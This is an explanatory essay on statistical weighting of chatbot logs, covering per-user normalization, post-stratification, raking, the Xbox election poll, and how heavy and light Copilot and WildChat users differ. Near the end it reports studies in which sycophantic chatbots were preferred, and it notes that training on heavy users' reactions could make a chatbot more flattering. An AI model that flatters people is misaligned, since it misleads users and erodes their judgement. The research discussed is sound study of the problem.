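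Shared devices cause the opposite error. If the ninety light users live in households of three and each household shares a tablet, the log shows only thirty light users. Each light user gets a third of the intended weight, and the normalized estimate is 50%. People who share devices may also differ from those who don't, for instance in income, so the error can systematically give some groups more weight than others.

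Some products fail to recognize returning visitors. Google Cloud warns retailers who use its AI Commerce Search to keep visitor IDs consistent, because if the ID changes between a search and a purchase, the system can't link the two, and searches appear never to lead to purchases. In the extreme case, a site gives every visit a new ID, so each "user" has exactly one visit. Normalization then becomes per-visit weighting, and the log contains no sign of the mistake. The problem is milder when some people regularly delete their cookies, but each deletion still creates a new user with a full share of the weight.

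Normalization can also encourage cheating. It stops a single account from gaining influence by submitting many ratings, but it rewards anyone who opens many accounts and rates once from each. The automated traffic in WildChat, which apparently came from many network addresses, would have the same advantage, even though nobody designed it to sway a model.

Requiring a login helps with all of these problems, though families can share a login and one person can have several. Companies can also exclude accounts that look disposable, but these rules tend to exclude light users too. Angermaier and colleagues required an account to be at least six months old, with at least 100 posts, 40 followers and 40 followed accounts. Most throwaway accounts would fail that test, but so would the account of a real person who joined X years ago to read the news and has posted a dozen times.

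## The case for weighting users to match the public

Counting every user once gives an average over a product's users, which is a poor guide to the public if, for instance, few older people use the product. Survey statisticians face this problem in almost every poll. They hold that we can still learn about the public from an unrepresentative sample if we know how its composition differs from the public's and correct for the difference.

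The standard warning against uncorrected samples dates from 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* polled its subscribers along with owners of cars and telephones. More than two million people replied, and the magazine predicted a landslide for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues argue in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that pollsters shouldn't dismiss such samples altogether. Response rates in American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, so even a poll that dials random numbers now reaches an unusual group of people and depends on weighting.

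### Post-stratification and the combined weight

Post-stratification starts by dividing the public into groups, such as age bands, whose sizes are known from a census or a large survey. The analyst averages the logged users within each group, then combines the averages according to each group's share of the public:

estimate for the public = sum over groups of (group's share of the public × average among its logged users)

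Suppose that 75 of the invented chatbot's 100 users are under 35 and 25 are older, while the public is split evenly between the two age groups. All ten heavy users are under 35. The younger users prefer long answers 49.7% of the time on average, and the older ones 27%. Weighting the two groups equally, to match the public, gives an estimate of 38.3%, compared with 44% when every user counts equally and 69.4% when every event does.

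The same result follows from giving each event the weight

(group's share of the public / group's share of users) × (1 / the user's number of events)

The ratio of shares corrects for coverage skew, and dividing by the number of events corrects for activity skew.

| | Under 35, heavy | Under 35, light | 35 and over, light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Events per user | 50 | 2 | 2 |
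| Prefer long answers | 80% | 45% | 27% |
| Ratio of shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Weight of one event | 0.013 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Share of total weight | 6.7% | 43.3% | 50% |

Matching only the ages, without dividing by the number of events, would give 49.9%. Another easy mistake is to use a group's share of events (the kind of figure in OpenAI's Signals) in place of its share of users, which corrects for activity twice. In the example, the older group makes up 25% of users but supplies 7.4% of events, and using 7.4% in the formula would lower the estimate to about 31%.

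Weighting users to match the public reduces precision. The effective sample size is 155 events, compared with 221 when every user counts equally and 680 when every event counts equally.

Post-stratification works only if the analyst knows which group each user belongs to, every group has at least some users, and the users in each group resemble the non-users in it. The groups must also differ in their preferences. *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, a 2025 review of adjustment methods, stresses the need for variables that strongly predict the outcome. If younger and older users had the same preferences, weighting by age would add noise without correcting any bias.

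### Raking and inverse-probability weighting

Post-stratifying on several attributes at once requires knowing what share of the public falls into each combination, such as women over 65 with a degree. Analysts often know only the totals for each attribute. Raking adjusts the weights to match one attribute's totals, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weights match all of them.

Suppose a chatbot's younger users are 60 men and 15 women, its older users are 10 men and 15 women, and the public is evenly split by both age group and sex. Weighting the users to match the public on age gives 40 younger men, 10 younger women, 20 older men and 30 older women, so men have 60% of the weight. Matching on sex next brings men down to 50% but lowers the younger group's share to 45.8%. After a few more rounds, the weighted counts settle at 35.5 younger men, 14.5 younger women, 14.5 older men and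 35.5 older women.

Raking makes the sample's age and sex totals match the public's, but it preserves the association between age and sex in the sample. If younger users in the sample are more likely than older users to be men, and the public has equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, the raked sample still has too many younger men and older women.

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the probability that a person with given characteristics appears in the log, and weights each logged person by one divided by that probability. Suppose the town of a thousand has 500 residents in each age group. Then 15% of the younger residents and 5% of the older ones use the chatbot, so younger users get a weight of 6.7 and older users get a weight of 20. Post-stratification produces the same three-to-one ratio.

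The method is more useful when many characteristics affect who uses a product, because a regression can estimate the probability that someone uses it from all of them together. But the regression requires data on non-users, or at least the number of people of each kind in the population. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) estimates these probabilities for social media from users' demographics and allows them to differ between countries.

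### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

When analysts divide users by many attributes, most combinations contain few people or none, so their raw averages are useless. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, replaces these averages with predictions from a model. The model estimates an adjustment for each category, such as "women" or "over 65", using everyone in that category. It shrinks the adjustments that rest on little data towards zero. In the simplest version, the fraction of a group's observed deviation from the average that remains after shrinking is

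variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within the group / number of people in it)

If true group averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and individual yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of 50, the estimate for a group of four people keeps 14% of the group's observed deviation, and the estimate for a group of 400 keeps 94%. The analyst then predicts the average for every combination of attributes, including those with no one in the data, and weights each prediction by that combination's share of the public.

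### Polling Xbox players about an election

Wang and colleagues tested MRP on a sample about as unrepresentative as the *Literary Digest*'s. They ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox platform for the last 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. It drew 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, more than 30,000 of whom answered at least five times. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney.

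*High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, describes a poll that people could answer at most once a day. Each day's estimate used four days of answers, so nobody could count more than four times in it, which limited the influence of heavy respondents.

Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Together, the categories of these eight variables form 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents. The researchers fitted one regression for whether a person supported either major candidate, and another for whether a person who supported one of them chose Barack Obama. Each regression has 74 adjustments, one for every category, plus a term for how Obama had done in the respondent's state in 2008. Each therefore estimates fewer than a hundred numbers to make predictions for all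 176,256 cells.

The team weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. The usual government survey doesn't record party, and exit polls from 2012 would not have been available before the election.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the actual result of about 52% by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points and the median error was 1.8. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, who are rare on Xbox, was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

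In the last few days before the election, Wang and colleagues' national estimate was closer to the result than Pollster.com's average of hundreds of standard polls, which is a demanding comparison. The paper shows this in a chart and doesn't give Pollster.com's error. Wang and colleagues then converted current support into a forecast, which gave Obama an 88% chance of winning, compared with 91% in a forecast based on traditional polls.

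Simple raking also removed the apparent Romney landslide, but its estimates of Obama's support were consistently higher than the average of standard polls. Gelman and colleagues note that raking can give very large weights to people from under-sampled groups, which makes its estimates noisy.

This is strong evidence that weighting can correct a badly skewed sample, but it comes from one election, and the researchers published their estimates after they knew the result. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), co-written by a member of the Xbox team, acknowledges that opt-in polls of this kind lack a theoretical foundation and that researchers must use judgement to choose the adjustment variables.

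### Why the Xbox correction worked

The large sample helped. If women made up 7% of respondents, about 24,000 women took part, far more than in an ordinary national poll. A small sample with the same skew would have given the model little information about women.

The choice of attributes mattered more, because party and past vote are strong predictors of how someone will vote, and the exit polls show how common each combination is among voters. Young men who play on an Xbox may differ politically from other young men, but much of that difference disappears among people who belong to the same party and voted the same way in 2008. Past vote may not have been essential, because the estimates were stable with only sex, age, state, race and party in the model.

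Weighting by party also helps to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answers. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) used the same Xbox data to show that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. The same problem can occur in product logs. If satisfied users stop leaving ratings after an update, the average rating falls even if nobody has changed their mind.

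Weighting by past vote is less reliable when people misreport how they voted. A 2016 tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times weighted its panel by how people said they had voted in 2012. The Los Angeles Times (2016) explains in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* that some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. Weighting on those claims can leave too few real Obama voters in the sample. Removing this weight generally moved the poll by one or two points, and in three of its 14 weeks it changed the leader from Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton.

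### What a click log or chat log lacks

An ordinary log rarely contains information like the Xbox respondents' answers to eight questions. It may record a country, a device and perhaps a declared age, but these may predict little about whether someone likes long answers. There is also no exit poll to show how many members of the public preferred long answers last year, or election result to check the weighted estimate against.

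A company could survey a random sample of the public about the kinds of answers they like, ask its users the same questions, and weight the users to match. The survey responses would then play a role closer to that of past vote in the Xbox polling, though the survey would already answer part of the question.

Researchers can obtain basic demographics by asking users. Karnam and colleagues surveyed the 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, which let them link demographic details to complete records of use. *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?* (2020) used Facebook's advertising system to count the platform's American users by seven attributes, including education and political leaning. Such counts provide each group's share of users for the weighting formula, but they don't show which group a particular user belongs to.

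The alternative is to infer group membership from what people write. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) did this for 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties. They estimated each person's age, gender, income and education from their tweets, weighted users to match the census, and used the resulting word frequencies to predict four measures of county health and life satisfaction. Because they computed word frequencies for each user before averaging over the county, prolific tweeters had no extra influence.

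Standard weighting often made the predictions worse. Without weights, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.640. Weighting by education raised it to 0.648, but weighting by income lowered it to 0.599 and weighting by age to 0.487. All six combinations of attributes and methods that the team tried also did worse than no weighting.

Part of the problem was that the inferred ages were too low. The typical county's median inferred age was about 22, while survey data suggested that the median Twitter user was nearly 29. Some of the skew that the weights corrected was therefore an error in the inference. The test is also indirect, because it measures how well language predicts differences between counties. Noisy weights can hurt those predictions even if they bring each county's average closer to the truth.

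### Small groups and extreme weights

The other problem was small groups, since some counties had only about a hundred users to divide among ten or so age bands. If a group makes up 20% of the public but 2% of users, each member gets a weight of 10, so two people in a sample of a hundred account for a fifth of the estimate.

The 2016 tracking poll, for example, weighted small groups such as young minority voters. One of its panelists was a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois who supported Trump. In *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*, Miller (2016) quotes a report that he sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one. He could improve Trump's margin by one point in a panel of around 3,000 people.

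In a sample of 3,000, a panelist with 30 times the average weight carries 1% of the total. Even if everyone else had equal weights, his weight alone would cut the effective sample size to about 2,340. The Los Angeles Times replied that his effect was often less than a point, and that another heavily weighted young Black man in the panel supported Clinton. But the second man offsets the first only in weeks when both take part.

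Trimming replaces every weight above some limit with the limit itself. Suppose one of the hundred chatbot users is over 75, and people over 75 make up 10% of the public, so that user's weight is 10. With only two events, our measurement of the user's preference could plausibly have a standard deviation of 37 points, in which case this person alone contributes 3.7 points of standard error.

Trimming the weight to 3 reduces that to 1.2 points. But the group now has only 3.2% of the total weight, so if people over 75 prefer long answers 20 points less often than everyone else, the estimate is 1.4 points too high. The combined error from this group, the square root of the sum of the two squared figures, is 1.8 points, so trimming is clearly worthwhile here.

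With ten thousand users in the same proportions, a hundred would be over 75. Without trimming, they would contribute only 0.4 points to the standard error, but trimming would still introduce a bias of 1.4 points. The best limit rises as the log grows, as with the caps on eBay customers' spending.

Giorgi and colleagues used gentler remedies. They merged neighbouring bands until each had a minimum number of users, and they smoothed the weights by adding k imaginary users with the same composition as the public:

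smoothed share of users = (users in the group + k × group's share of the public) / (all users + k)

If a group makes up 20% of the public but only two of the hundred users in a sample, k = 10 lowers the weight from 10 to 5.5. After the team corrected the inferred incomes and merged income bands with fewer than 50 users, weighting by income raised the average correlation to 0.674. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the team appears to have chosen such settings using the same accuracy measure it reports.

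Weighting on finer groups involves the same trade-off. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) compares weighting methods on polls from the 2016 US election. Weights that also matched combinations of attributes balanced the sample better than raking, but more of those weights were large, so the effective sample size was somewhat smaller and the confidence intervals slightly wider.

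### Weighted data about chatbots

Published work that applies these weights to a chatbot's own logs is hard to find. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) comes close, using browsing records from a panel of 45,386 US households. It counts their ChatGPT sessions and conventional searches, and weights the households to match the population by age and income. The records leave out mobile devices and show how much people use ChatGPT, but not which answers they prefer.

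The choice of target population can change a survey's estimates. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, several weighting schemes that aimed to represent AI users gave similar results. Raking the same sample to the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 points on average and lowered the share who mainly used ChatGPT from 58% to 52%. According to the paper, the public is the wrong target for its question, which is about AI users.

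Preferences between chatbots also vary with age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at a time and choose between them. They fitted a multilevel model to the choices and weighted the results to census data. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

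One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Rankings based on a log made up mostly of young users would probably overrate it. Petrova and colleagues, who work for the recruitment platform Prolific, recruited similar numbers of people from each group so that none would be very small, but a company can't do that with a log it has already collected.

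Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, went further and trained models on weighted preferences. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which people score competing chatbot answers and report their demographics. It supplied 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. The weight on each comparison has the same form as the combined weight:

(rater's demographic weight) × (1 / the rater's number of comparisons)

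The demographic weight comes from a lottery like those used to select citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws panels of 145 raters that match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. A rater's weight is their probability of being drawn. Raters from groups with few members in the pool tend to have higher probabilities because there are fewer of them to fill each panel's quotas.

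To compare the trained models, the team had GPT-5.2 rank their answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

This gain is small, and it can't be attributed to demographic weighting alone. The unweighted version counted every comparison equally, so the weighting both changed the demographic balance and reduced the influence of prolific raters. A third version that weighted each rater equally would separate the two effects.

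Training on a single panel of 145 raters worked much better than training on the weighted data, beating the unweighted version 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so demographic balance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The panel model also went through its 5,737 comparisons about twenty times, while the others went through the full dataset twice. But shorter training narrowed the gaps only modestly and left the ranking unchanged, so the team may have drawn an unusually good panel by chance.

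## Whether heavy users want different things

Activity skew biases an average only if users' activity levels are correlated with their preferences. Much of the dispute between per-event weighting and per-user normalization therefore depends on the empirical question of whether heavy users want different things from light users.

Researchers know a fair amount about what heavy and light users do with chatbots, but very little about whether the two groups prefer different answers to the same question.

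### Twelve thousand Copilot users

The most detailed comparison comes from Microsoft. Hicke and Tomlinson took conversations from the English-language version of Bing Copilot between January and September 2024, and excluded anyone who appeared in the first three months so that most remaining users would be new. They then sampled 11,905 people, with roughly equal numbers for each count of active days, and analysed all 812,650 of their conversations. Light users here were active on 1 to 10 days between April and September, and heavy users on 26 or more.

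GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each conversation by subject (one of thirty), purpose (one of nine), and whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. The instructions for subject and purpose closely follow earlier ones. The larger GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with people's when it used those earlier instructions.

The completion labels are much less reliable. Hicke and Tomlinson labelled 300 WildChat conversations and agreed with each other on only 62%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 between the two of them, and 0.29 and 0.12 between each of them and the model. They had deliberately included many conversations that the model had marked as incomplete, and they estimate that in a typical mix they would have agreed with the model 72% and 81% of the time. Many of the disputed conversations had no real task, such as one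 in which the user only wrote "Hi".

The table shows the share of conversations on selected subjects, with WildChat's light users for comparison.

| Subject | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
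| Business and finance | 9.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Heavy Copilot users wrote and programmed more, and asked less about gadgets, homes and holidays. Hicke and Tomlinson call these users' tasks more professional, but the instructions define "professional writing" as essays, articles and theses, so some of that writing may be schoolwork.

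Heavy and light users differ in what they discuss, but not enormously. About 15 of every 100 conversations by light users would have to change subject to match the heavy users' mix across all thirty subjects. The gap is probably wider for a typical light user, because the sample contains as many people with ten active days as with one, while one-day users are far more common on Copilot itself.

Heavy users' conversations also received the "completed" label more often for most purposes. The difference was 19.3 percentage points for summaries, 15.1 for translation, 7.9 for analysis and 3.6 for simple factual questions. For finding a website, heavy users' conversations received the label less often, by 4.8 points. Given the weak agreement, Hicke and Tomlinson treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the request was, so heavy users may simply ask clearer questions.

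### Differences from the first conversations

People who became heavy users already behaved differently from light users in their first conversations, so learning through use appears to explain little of the difference between them. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, and completion rose by at most 2%. The differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as these changes.

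Copilot users' requests changed about three times as much across the whole group as they did for individual users. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days of the study to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of this change came from newcomers. Among people active on only one to four days, those who joined later already had the newer habits.

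If light users gradually became like heavy users, a log dominated by heavy users would show what everyone will want once they have some experience, which could justify per-event weighting. The Copilot data give little support to that idea, because heavy users look more like a different group of people than like light users with more practice.

Heavy users may also be the people whom the product happened to suit, since someone whose first requests work well has more reason to come back than someone whose requests fail. In that case the differences between heavy users and others would exist from the start but still partly reflect the product's strengths. The comparison could also miss very quick learning, because the first quarter of a heavy user's active days covers at least six days.

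### WildChat's light users resemble heavy Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat conversations from before September 2024. WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of heavy Copilot users than to that of light ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ, was 0.19 for heavy users and 0.28 for light users. The mix of conversation purposes showed the same pattern, with divergences of 0.26 and 0.34.

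WildChat is thus closer to Copilot's heavy users than to its light ones, but not very close to either. About 25 of every 100 conversations by WildChat's light users would have to change subject to match the mix of subjects among Copilot's heavy users, compared with 32 to match its light users. The difference between Copilot's own light and heavy users is only 15.

WildChat's unusual mix of conversations comes mainly from coverage skew. WildChat reached people through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so even people who tried it once were likely to be enthusiasts. Counting each user once would not correct the mix, because nearly all users have a single conversation and those conversations already show it. Heavy and light users differ much less within WildChat than on Copilot, though errors in identifying people by network address may hide some of the difference.

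Developers have used WildChat to train models and to build benchmarks such as WildBench, which tests models on challenging requests from real users. A benchmark that drew WildChat conversations at random would give creative writing about six times the weight it has among light Copilot users, and travel about a fifth of the weight it has among them. A model could score higher on such a benchmark by writing better stories, without getting better at answering the questions casual users ask.

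Reporting scores by subject would let anyone weight the subjects to match their own users. Reweighting would not help if the few WildChat users who asked about travel also asked unusual travel questions. Copilot's light users don't represent the public either, but they differ enough from WildChat's users to make WildChat a poor default sample of "real users".

### How use can grow while habits stay the same

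In June 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures seem at first to contradict the finding that individuals barely change.

Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot study looks at what people do on the days they use the product, while OpenAI counts all messages over 28 days. Someone who goes from using a chatbot two days a week to three, and has the same sort of conversations each day, sends 50% more messages without changing any habit that the Copilot study measured.

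OpenAI's count of tasks is also cumulative, so it can never fall. If a person asks for a recipe in January and never again, their count still includes recipes in June. On Copilot, the number of different subjects and purposes within each quarter of a person's active days fell by 10% to 30% as people settled on the uses that suited them.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found a similar pattern in how WildChat users phrase their requests. The paper separates the wording that carries a request, such as "please" or "can you", from the task itself. Among 2,032 long-term users, the average number of different tasks grew steadily from about 4 after five conversations to 14 after twenty, while the number of different phrasings grew only from about 2.2 to 3.5. Each user settled into their own style, mostly within the first five conversations, and users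 did not become more alike.

People who leave complicate all such comparisons. If 100 people join, 40 quit, and the other 60 end up sending 50% more messages, average use across all 100 has fallen by 10%. OpenAI excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days to avoid dividing by zero. Its notes don't say whether someone who quit in the third month counts as zero or drops out of the average. If quitters drop out, the 50% describes only people who liked ChatGPT enough to stay.

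The six-month figure also covers only the earliest accounts in the sample. OpenAI sampled accounts created from 15 October 2025 onward and followed them until 31 May 2026, so only those created in the first six or seven weeks could be followed for six months.

The Copilot study similarly misses people who quit, because they have no later days to compare, and it excludes people with fewer than four active days from this part of the analysis. Zhu and colleagues found that users who varied their phrasing more at the start stayed longer. Long-term users may therefore have been unusual from the beginning, which would make them a poor guide to what the people who left would have wanted.

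### Copying friends on Last.fm

A light user's clicks may also be weaker evidence of that person's own taste. Last.fm, a music site, let people mark songs as "loved" and showed them their friends' recent choices on the home page. Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds*, tried to estimate how often people loved a song because a friend had.

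Friends tend to have similar tastes, so a shared choice is weak evidence that one copied the other. Sharma and Cosley matched each friend with a stranger who was about equally active and whose past choices overlapped about equally with the user's. They then counted how many of the user's new loves appeared among the ten latest choices of the friends and of the strangers, and used the difference to estimate copying. About 1.5% of loves matched the friends' recent choices, but by this estimate copying accounted for only 0.3%.

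The estimated share was higher among users who loved fewer songs. Light users may be more impressionable, or everyone may copy a song or two from the page now and then, which would make up a smaller share of a heavy user's choices. In both cases, a light user's click is slightly weaker evidence of personal taste, which is a reason to give heavy users somewhat more weight.

The effect is too small to matter much. More than three quarters of the users studied showed no copying, and copying explained less than 1% of actions across Last.fm, Goodreads, Flixster and Flickr. Even if light users copied ten times as often as the Last.fm average, 97% of the tracks they marked as loved would still be their own choices. However, the Last.fm data end in 2014, when the site listed friends' choices in chronological order. A feed ranked by an algorithm to attract clicks might have more influence.

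### Different tasks or different values

Heavy users could want different things because they bring different tasks or because they prefer different answers to the same request. The Copilot study measures only the tasks.

Suppose everyone wants a long answer to 80% of programming questions and 30% of travel questions. Heavy users ask about programming 90% of the time and light users 20% of the time, and the rest of their questions are about travel. In the log, heavy users would prefer long answers in 75% of their conversations and light users in 40%, although the two groups agree about every kind of question. The event average and the user average would differ, but the difference would hardly matter to a chatbot that can tell a programming question from a travel question, because it could learn the right length for each.

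Values are harder to handle because a request often doesn't reveal how much the person wants a chatbot to flatter them, contradict them, or volunteer a moral opinion. These choices also arise across many tasks. If heavy users enjoy flattery more than light users do, a chatbot trained on their reactions could become more flattering to everyone.

What people use an assistant for can be related to how they want it to behave. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports that some people wanted a friendly, chatty assistant and others a purely factual one. It also cites earlier work in which such preferences depended on whether people saw the chatbot as a companion or a tool. Heavy Copilot users lean towards writing and programming, so they might prefer the factual style, but this is a guess because neither that paper nor the Copilot study compares preferred styles by amount of use.

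### What preference studies have measured so far

Studies of flattery come close to testing whether heavy users want different things. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The result held across the topics people discussed, but the main findings don't compare frequent and infrequent chatbot users.

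*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Sycophancy also made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict, and this effect barely changed after adjustment for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. This hints that the susceptibility is broadly shared. But people's attitudes to AI don't show how often they use it, and the adjusted result is about how sycophancy affects their judgment, not which answers they prefer.

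Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked participants about their past use of chatbots, then had them discuss policy questions with one of four versions of an assistant. On a five-point scale, participants rated the version that put accuracy first 0.78 points less respectful than the ordinary version. The published results compare the versions but don't separate heavy users from light ones. Doing so would be difficult, because 200 participants across four versions leaves about 50 for each version, or about 25 heavy and 25 light users if the split is even.

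There is even less evidence on politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political conversations recur but are a minority in three collections of chats, including WildChat. On Copilot, law and politics made up 3.4% of light users' conversations and 4.2% of heavy users'. These figures measure how often people raise political subjects but don't show which answers they like.

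bb.lv's *Psychopaths Use AI the Most* (2025), a news report on research that used browsing histories, says that political views had no systematic connection with how often people used AI. If that holds generally, giving heavy users extra weight should not tilt a log far to the left or right. It would not rule out small correlations, though, and a small correlation can matter when use is very unequal.

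Public data already allow a partial check. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults and recorded how often they used chatbots and where they placed themselves on a left-right political scale. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could test whether daily users have different politics from occasional ones, or trust chatbots more about elections. The survey can't show which of two answers a person would prefer, and its online sample seems unusually keen on chatbots, since 92.7% had used one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey of Britain.

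### A test that would settle it

A chatbot company could test directly whether heavy users want different things. It would draw accounts at random from groups with different amounts of logged use, show everyone the same requests, and ask which of two unlabelled answers they preferred. The two answers in each pair would differ in only one trait, such as length, flattery, political slant or readiness to refuse. Everyone would judge the same requests, so a difference in preferences could not come from a different mix of tasks. Each person would judge the same number of pairs, so heavy users would have no extra influence.

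The company should measure activity from its logs rather than people's memories. In research described by bb.lv, self-reported and recorded AI use had a correlation of only 0.329, so self-reports explained about 11% of the variation in recorded use. Sorting people by what they remember would put some in the wrong group, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

Heavy and light users could have different preferences simply because heavy users are younger. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 34% of Americans aged 30 to 49 and 31% of those under 30 use chatbots daily, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Petrova and colleagues found that preferences between chatbots vary with age. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would control for this. If they agree within every age group, weighting events by age would remove the bias without per-user normalization.

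The covariance identity can be used to estimate how many users the test needs. Suppose users are evenly split on a yes-or-no preference, and the standard deviation of events per user is twice the mean. The gap between the event average and the user average then equals the correlation between use and preference, so a correlation of 0.05 puts the two averages five percentage points apart. Detecting this correlation with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, requires a random sample of about 3,100 users.

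The company should sample extra heavy users and weight them back down, because the few heaviest accounts affect the gap most. It should also pay former users to take part. A parallel survey could include people who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts them at 51% of American adults, compared with 4% who use chatbots almost constantly.

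A single round of this test would show whether heavy users have different preferences, but not whether heavy use caused them. A follow-up could build on the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic or neutral version felt slightly better understood by it over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. A longer trial could encourage a random subset of new users to chat more often, and have all participants judge the same pairs of answers before and after. If the encouraged group came to like flattery more, the chatbot itself would have caused part of the preference that the log records among heavy users.

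## Whether weighting can stand in for people who left no data

A weight changes how much a person's events count, so it has no effect for someone with no events. Inverse-probability weighting would have to divide by zero for a person with no chance of appearing in the log. A longer log will eventually include people who open a chatbot once a month, but not people who never open it.

Post-stratification accounts for people who left no data by treating users as representative of non-users in the same group. Sceptics reply that choosing to use a product is itself evidence of what someone wants. For example, two retired teachers might share the same age, town and pension. One talks to a chatbot every morning because she enjoys its long, friendly answers, while the other tried it once on a friend's phone, found it tiresome and never signed up. Weighting by age, place and income uses the first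 woman's taste to estimate the second's. The Xbox election poll largely avoided this problem because its organizers knew respondents' party and past vote, but logs rarely contain anything so closely related to the preference being measured.

In the hundred-user example, weighting by age and activity gave an estimate of 38.3% for the public's preference for long answers. Suppose that 40% of each age group never use the chatbot and that only 20% of these people prefer long answers. Suppose also that the logged users in each age group are typical of the other 60%. The public's true figure is then

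0.6 × 38.3% + 0.4 × 20% = 31%

The weighted estimate is still 38.3% whether the log covers a hundred users or a million. Adding events narrows the margin of error but does not correct the estimate.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error:

average among recorded people − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

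The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. If everyone has the same answer, σ is 0 and any sample gives the right result. In the middle term, f is the share of the population in the data. This term is 0 when the data cover everyone, 1 when they cover half the population and about 10 when they cover 1%.

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if people who prefer long answers are more likely to be in the log, and zero if being in the log is unrelated to that preference.

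Meng's formula follows from the covariance identity for heavy users if we replace n, the number of events per user, with R, which is 1 for a recorded person and 0 for anyone else. The mean of R is f, so the gap is Cov(R, answer) / f. The standard deviation of R is √(f × (1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f × (1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. In this sense, coverage skew is an extreme case of activity skew, in which some people have an n of zero.

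Suppose the invented log grows until it includes everyone who ever uses the chatbot, so that f is 0.6. If each person simply prefers long answers or doesn't, σ is 0.462 and ρ is 0.194, and the error is 0.194 × 0.816 × 0.462, or 7.3 percentage points. A random sample of only about 40 people would typically be just as far off. Meng's effective sample size is the size of a random sample with the same expected squared error, so it counts bias as well as noise:

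effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

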